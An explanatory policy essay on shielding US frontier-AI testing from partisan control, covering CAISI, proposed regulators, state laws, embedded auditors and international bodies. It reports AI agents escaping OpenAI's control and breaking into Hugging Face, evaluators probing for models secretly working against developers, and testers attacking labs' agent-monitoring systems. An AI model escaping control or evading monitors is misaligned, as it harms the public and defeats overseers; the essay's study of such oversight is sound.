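The best-known evidence for independence comes from central banks. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence and compared the scores with inflation between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 per cent a year. New Zealand, which had the least independent bank, averaged 7.6 per cent, and Spain, with the next lowest score, averaged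 8.5. Independence did not seem to reduce growth or employment.

Critics doubted that independence had caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent bank and stable prices. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. If Posen is right, an AI agency would stay independent only while some powerful group wanted it to, even if a statute guaranteed its independence.

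Studies of American agencies are closer to the case of AI testing. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) used the grades that George W. Bush's budget office gave 614 federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees scored about five points lower out of 100 than those run by career managers. The career managers had usually worked in their bureaus for longer, and that experience was associated with better grades. Presidents may send appointees to the most troubled programmes, which would exaggerate the gap, but Bush's budget office had no obvious reason to mark down his appointees.

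Party limits also had some effect while presidents observed them. In *Partisan Balance with Bite*, Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel (2018) studied more than 500 appointments to 23 agencies and estimated each person's politics from campaign donations. Presidents could once fill the other party's seats with people who mostly agreed with them. As the parties drew apart, such people became rare, and the seats went to real opponents. That effect depends on presidents filling the seats and leaving the occupants in place, which they no longer have to do after the Slaughter ruling.

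### Two bipartisan bodies that failed

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board. The office produced about 750 studies. In 1995, soon after Republicans won both houses, Congress cut off its funding of roughly $22 million a year. Supporters of the cut said that other bodies could do the work and that Congress should trim its own budget first. Some conservatives also resented a 1984 paper from the office that cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans.

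A Republican, Amo Houghton of New York, led the effort to save the office, so the vote wasn't purely partisan. The balanced board gave the office's reports credibility but couldn't protect its budget. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so the office still exists on paper, without staff or money. An AI panel that only investigated and informed might be safe from the president but still lose its funding in the same way.

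The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, failed in a different way, through deadlock. It has six seats, no more than three for one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that members had deadlocked on 2.9 per cent of their substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006, and on about 30 per cent in those closed in 2016. Some deadlock is by design, because Congress didn't want one party to investigate the other alone. But a campaign that expects a tie has less reason to obey the law. The commission also fell below four members in the spring of 2025 and could no longer open investigations.

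A lot would depend on how an AI commission's rules treat a tie. A 3–3 vote would let a company release a dangerous model if the commission needs a majority to block it, but would keep the model off the market if the commission needs a majority to approve it. A party that dislikes regulation would therefore want the rule that requires a majority to block, because its members could then prevent a block by voting against it.

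### CAISI as it is now

CAISI, the federal testing centre, has only one of the formal protections in the table, which is that it has published some of its research methods. No statute sets out its duties, and a commerce secretary can change them. It had three heads in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job within days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has been acting head since.

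Burns's removal comes close to failing the loyalty test. A White House could sincerely worry about a director judging a former employer's models. But Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July, so a past job with a developer didn't rule someone out of a senior post. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was in court against the administration at the time.

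CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund raises that to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has long wanted more AI testing, but its budget figures agree with FedScoop's.

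CAISI has lacked influence as well as money. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reported that its findings had little influence on a contest among people close to Trump, including the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and Sacks. A month later the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for reporting software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

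In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, though its reports on some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, are public. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. The centre could use more influence, since nobody consulted it about Mythos.

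### Three ways to build a stronger regulator

The most modest proposal is to write CAISI into law. On 25 June, the House Science Committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need about $100 million, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported that. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needs more resources, partly because its experts could earn far more in private companies.

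If the bill passed, a commerce secretary could no longer close CAISI on their own, which might make it easier to recruit staff. But a president could still find ways to replace its director, and the White House could withhold its reports unless the law required publication. The bill also orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy Department, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote business.

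Other people want an agency that would have to approve a frontier model before its release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new drugs. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. The president can fire the FDA's commissioner at will, so the agency's independence depends on career scientists, outside advisers and a legal standard of proof, which don't always protect it. In 2004, under George W. Bush, its leaders refused to allow sales of a morning-after pill without a prescription, although its advisers had backed the change 23 to 4. In 2011, Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency when it was ready to lift the remaining age limit on sales without a prescription. A federal judge later called her decision politically motivated. Both times, outsiders could see that something had gone wrong because the evidence and the usual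 standard were public.

Drug-style approval may not suit AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) argues that the product is hard to define and that nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the worst harms. Unlike a pill, which stays the same after approval, an AI model keeps changing as its developers update it, and other companies build agents on top of it. Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

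A federal charter, like the one a national bank needs, would cover that case. Bank examiners, who are funded by fees from the banks, monitor a bank continuously and can order changes long before it fails. AI examiners could inspect training and internal use in the same way. But a regulator that can revoke a company's charter can close the company. Anthropic lost its federal customers through Trump's ban in February 2026. If he had also controlled its charter, he could have threatened the whole business. Republicans have similar fears about Democrats. They accuse Obama's officials of pressing banks to drop gun dealers and payday lenders.

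| Proposal | What officials could do | Main advantage | What a president could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as it is | Test models that companies volunteer | Already has staff and agreements | Replace its head, change its duties or close it |
| CAISI in statute | The same, with more money | Only Congress could close it | Replace its head and limit what it publishes, unless the law forbids it |
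| Agency like the FDA | Block a model until it passes | Companies must show evidence first | Replace its head and press for particular decisions |
| Charters like those for banks | Supervise, restrict or close a developer | Covers training and internal use | Threaten the charter of a critic |

Giving an agency more power helps it guard against dangerous models, but also gives a faction more reason to want control of it. The Slaughter ruling makes this worse because the powers that make a regulator effective also bring its leaders under the president's control. According to NDTV, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested avoiding this problem with an independent, industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The president wouldn't choose its leaders, but the companies might, which could replace partisan capture with industry capture.

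### The case for leaving AI to elected politicians

The democratic objection to insulating an agency is that it takes decisions away from the people who will have to live with them. Roberts made the general case in the Slaughter ruling, writing that when officials use power badly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". If five commissioners with long terms make a terrible decision about AI, voters can't remove them, and the president can truthfully say it wasn't his choice.

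The experts who run independent agencies are not neutral either. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a failed Senate candidate with ties to the lumber industry who owed his seat to party loyalty. Gorsuch added that policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when experts do it. Roberts argued that agencies free of the president often become more dependent on Congress. If so, insulating an agency from the president only changes which politicians influence it.

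The danger of entrenchment is greater for an AI regulator because so few people are qualified to run one. Most of them have worked for a handful of companies or belong to a small research community in which many people take the risk of human extinction seriously. If a Democratic president and Congress filled a commission with them in 2029 for ten-year terms, voters who thought these fears were overblown could win two presidential elections without changing its majority. A Republican government could just as easily fill it with investors who think the fears are nonsense. The law would protect the views of whichever faction filled the commission first, and a party that expects to lose the next election has the most reason to pass such a law.

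The decisions are also too important to hand over to an independent agency. They involve weighing a small chance of catastrophe against new medicines, lost jobs against cheaper goods, and caution at home against the risk that China gets ahead. Technical expertise doesn't give anyone the right to make those choices for everyone else. Voters don't seem to be the problem, either. Most in both parties support compulsory safety tests, but their representatives failed to pass them. If politicians have ignored the public on AI safety, it makes little sense to move the decision further from the public.

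### Can experts do the testing while politicians set the goal?

The usual reply is that voters can control the goal and leave the testing to specialists. Economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer made a similar distinction for central banks in 1994. The British government, for example, sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and since 1997 the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. Congress could similarly decide that no company may release a model that gives an untrained person serious help in making a deadly pathogen, and let specialists test which models do.

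This answers much of the objection. Voters gain nothing when a politician can change a test result, and they can't judge a government's AI policy if they never see the results. An independent tester gives them the information they need to hold the government to account, as honest unemployment figures do. If voters decide the rule is too strict, Congress can change it.

The division works well for inflation because inflation is a single number that anyone can look up. AI safety has no such number, and whoever decides how closely to test models also partly decides how many fail. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that test after making a serious mistake, which evaluators would find only by examining every step.

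Someone also has to choose the pass mark. Suppose untrained volunteers complete 20 per cent of the steps towards a pathogen without a model and 30 per cent with it. A biologist can measure that increase, but whether it is too much depends on how the model's benefits compare with the added danger, and on who gets the benefits and who faces the danger. Congress could set the pass mark in law, but it would then be slow to change. If Congress leaves the choice to the agency, experts are again setting policy.

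The hardest decision is whether to stop a leading model after a test has found a serious danger. Doing so could affect a war, the stock market and the race with China all at once. No president is likely to leave that decision to a panel of scientists, and there is a good argument that none should. The case for an independent agency is therefore much stronger for measuring danger than for deciding what to do about it.

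A law could require CAISI to test every frontier model against published criteria and release its findings within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The commerce secretary would still decide what to do, but would have to explain in writing any decision that went against the findings. These are procedural rules, so they should survive the Slaughter ruling. A president could still fire the director or ignore the results, but voters would know about it before the next election. The law would also have to require companies to submit their models for testing, because a company with something to hide could otherwise withhold its model.

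## Could states, outside auditors or international agreements protect safety rules?

Congress may never require companies to hand over their models for testing. But some safety rules already come from outside the federal government, and a president can't cancel those alone. State laws give the most protection because they impose legal duties on companies. Outside auditors can learn more about a model than any state official, but so far companies decide whether to let them in. International bodies share evidence and testing methods but have no power over companies or governments.

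### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

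A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The table shows where the laws differ. It draws on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and on two summaries by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

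| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
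| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |

In all three states, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. New York's maximum fines were originally ten times higher, but the state reduced them before the law took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

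Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, which the White House Accord doesn't require. But the company hires the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the company followed a framework the company itself wrote.

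That is a weakness of all three laws, because a vague promise creates much less legal duty than a precise one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that promised to put each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says that OpenAI then made three releases without assigning any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. OpenAI had assessed the models under a different framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI would have faced less legal risk by promising less.

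The penalties are also small. California's maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, and negligible for the largest.

California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. If an AI model breaks into another company's computers, injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, its developer probably has to report the break-in only if the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. A company could argue that the July attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify. The public won't see individual reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests, but the state will publish anonymised totals from January 2027.

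### California's case against OpenAI

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but California's biggest AI safety case is based on older, general laws. Rob Bonta, the state's Democratic attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed signs that they had escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

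If Congress overrides state AI rules, general laws may protect people better than SB 53, because the main preemption proposals would have let states keep their general consumer protection laws.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The concern is reasonable under the loyalty test, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar break-ins and OpenAI's president has donated mostly to Republicans. But Bonta had other reasons to start with OpenAI, including the size of the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he had subpoenaed the company in September, and he says it answered with little more than public material. The suit would look more partisan if his office never asked the other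 three companies the same questions.

Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, though employees who work on safety risks can sue if a company violates their whistleblower protections. One elected official therefore decides whether to enforce the duties to publish and report, and a future attorney general could ignore violations by companies that support their party.

### Republican states and the White House

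State safety bills have come from both parties. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine on transparency by AI developers, four proposed by Democrats, four by Republicans and one by sponsors from both parties. California's SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors, and the state Senate gave it final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Illinois law had wider support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. It passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to NBC News figures quoted on anintent.pages.dev.

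Trump has put pressure on states run by both parties. Government Technology reported that states that don't comply with his December 2025 order risk losing broadband money that Congress had approved. Rural Republican states have a lot to lose. The order exempts child safety laws, which gives Republican legislators a reason to focus on children instead of catastrophic risk. A bill in Republican-run Utah covered both by requiring developers to publish child protection plans and safety frameworks.

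Many Republican officials have resisted federal preemption of state AI laws. In November 2025, the attorneys general of Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana were among 36 from both parties who asked Congress not to override these laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*.

A president could also weaken SB 53 less openly through federal contracts, because the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with one. If the Pentagon signed a contract that forbade a developer from publishing anything about a model, the developer could claim that the contract overrides its duty to publish a risk summary. A court might disagree, but the summary could stay secret during the case. The Justice Department can also argue that a state violates the First Amendment when it forces companies to disclose information. If a court accepted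 that argument, all three laws would be at risk, since disclosure is their main requirement.

### Auditors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor inside a company doesn't have to rely on what the company chooses to report. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

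Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

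OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

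These agreements give the assessors less than the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but objected that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

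Outside testers have already found flaws in companies' safeguards. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Most evaluators work under worse conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that companies often give them limited model access, information and time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. Even the team at Anthropic is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

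### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR doesn't need the companies' money because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't work inside the companies without their permission, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An auditor may soften its findings if it expects a harsh report to end its access.

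Anthropic compares METR's team to bank examiners but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank can't send its examiners away, but no law requires Anthropic to let METR in, so either of them could presumably end the arrangement. OpenAI could end its work with Apollo or Transluce by not renewing it.

Keeping auditors independent of party politics is a separate problem. METR depends on donors, and Republicans have attacked Open Philanthropy's influence on Biden's AI policy. If an auditor's largest donor also gave millions to one party, the other party could easily dismiss its warnings, even if its tests were sound. A White House could also pressure an auditor through the company it audits, for example by hinting that Anthropic would get its federal contracts back if METR left. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

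Illinois could reduce both risks. It already charges large developers for the cost of running its law, so it could also collect money for audits and pick each company's auditor by lottery from an approved list. That way, neither the company nor the governor would choose. Industry and the political parties would still want to influence who gets on the list. The list might also be very short, since METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI.

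### What international bodies can do

The network of national AI safety institutes has survived since 2025, but it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States has stayed in it with eight other countries and the European Union, according to the German Marshall Fund. Members work together on the science of testing AI. They could keep using shared methods if American officials stopped, but the network can't make a company submit a model.

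The International AI Safety Report has also continued. An early update came out in October 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, and the 2026 edition followed. A president can ignore the report but would find it hard to suppress, because its authors are independent and many work outside the United States.

The United Nations now has its own 40-member scientific panel, which presented its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. That makes the panel harder to attack as partisan, but also leaves governments free to draw no policy conclusions from the evidence. The United States sent only a working-level representative to the accompanying conference, a White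 House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The panel's mandate lasts three years, and the conference is due to meet only once more.

A formal agreement between governments might not last. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A later president could also leave an AI agreement made without a Senate vote.

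American politicians have less control over European law, which applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term. European governments can also change their minds, and in 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months.

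### If a president stopped federal testing

Suppose today's laws and agreements are still in place when a new president takes office in January 2029 and orders an immediate end to all federal testing of frontier models. CAISI would stop testing at once, because no statute requires it to test. The NSA would lose its early access to new models, which depends on a previous president's order. The other protections would last longer.

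| Protection | Who can enforce it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Nobody | Testing ends the same day |
| The NSA's access of up to 30 days | Nobody | Ends the same day |
| The companies' promises in the Accord | Nobody | As long as each company chooses |
| Duties to publish and report in the three states | Each state's attorney general | Until the state repeals them, Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down |
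| Annual audits in Illinois | The Illinois attorney general | The same |
| Assessors inside companies | The company and the assessor, under their agreement | Until the agreement runs out or one side ends it |
| British tests of American models | Nobody | As long as the companies cooperate |

If a large developer released a new model that March, it would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment. If the model caused a critical incident, the developer would have 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California. During the year, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. The president, acting alone, couldn't cancel any of these duties.

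California has also prepared for the possible loss of federal rules. The state can allow companies to report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of its own. If a president cancelled that rule, the Office of Emergency Services would have to withdraw its approval, and companies would have to report to California again. But the law sets no deadline for withdrawing approval, so some incidents could go unreported in the meantime.

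The biggest loss would be the government's own tests. None of the three laws has state officials test models, so the states would depend on what companies and their auditors found. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in its ChatGPT Agent. CAISI combined them with another attack, and the combination succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Federal testers can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which private auditors usually can't see.

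Britain's institute could do some of this work. OpenAI has a voluntary agreement with it, and Anthropic lists it among its outside testers, along with CAISI and METR. But a US president who wanted less testing could ask the companies to withhold their models from the institute too, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026, and the companies would be free to agree.
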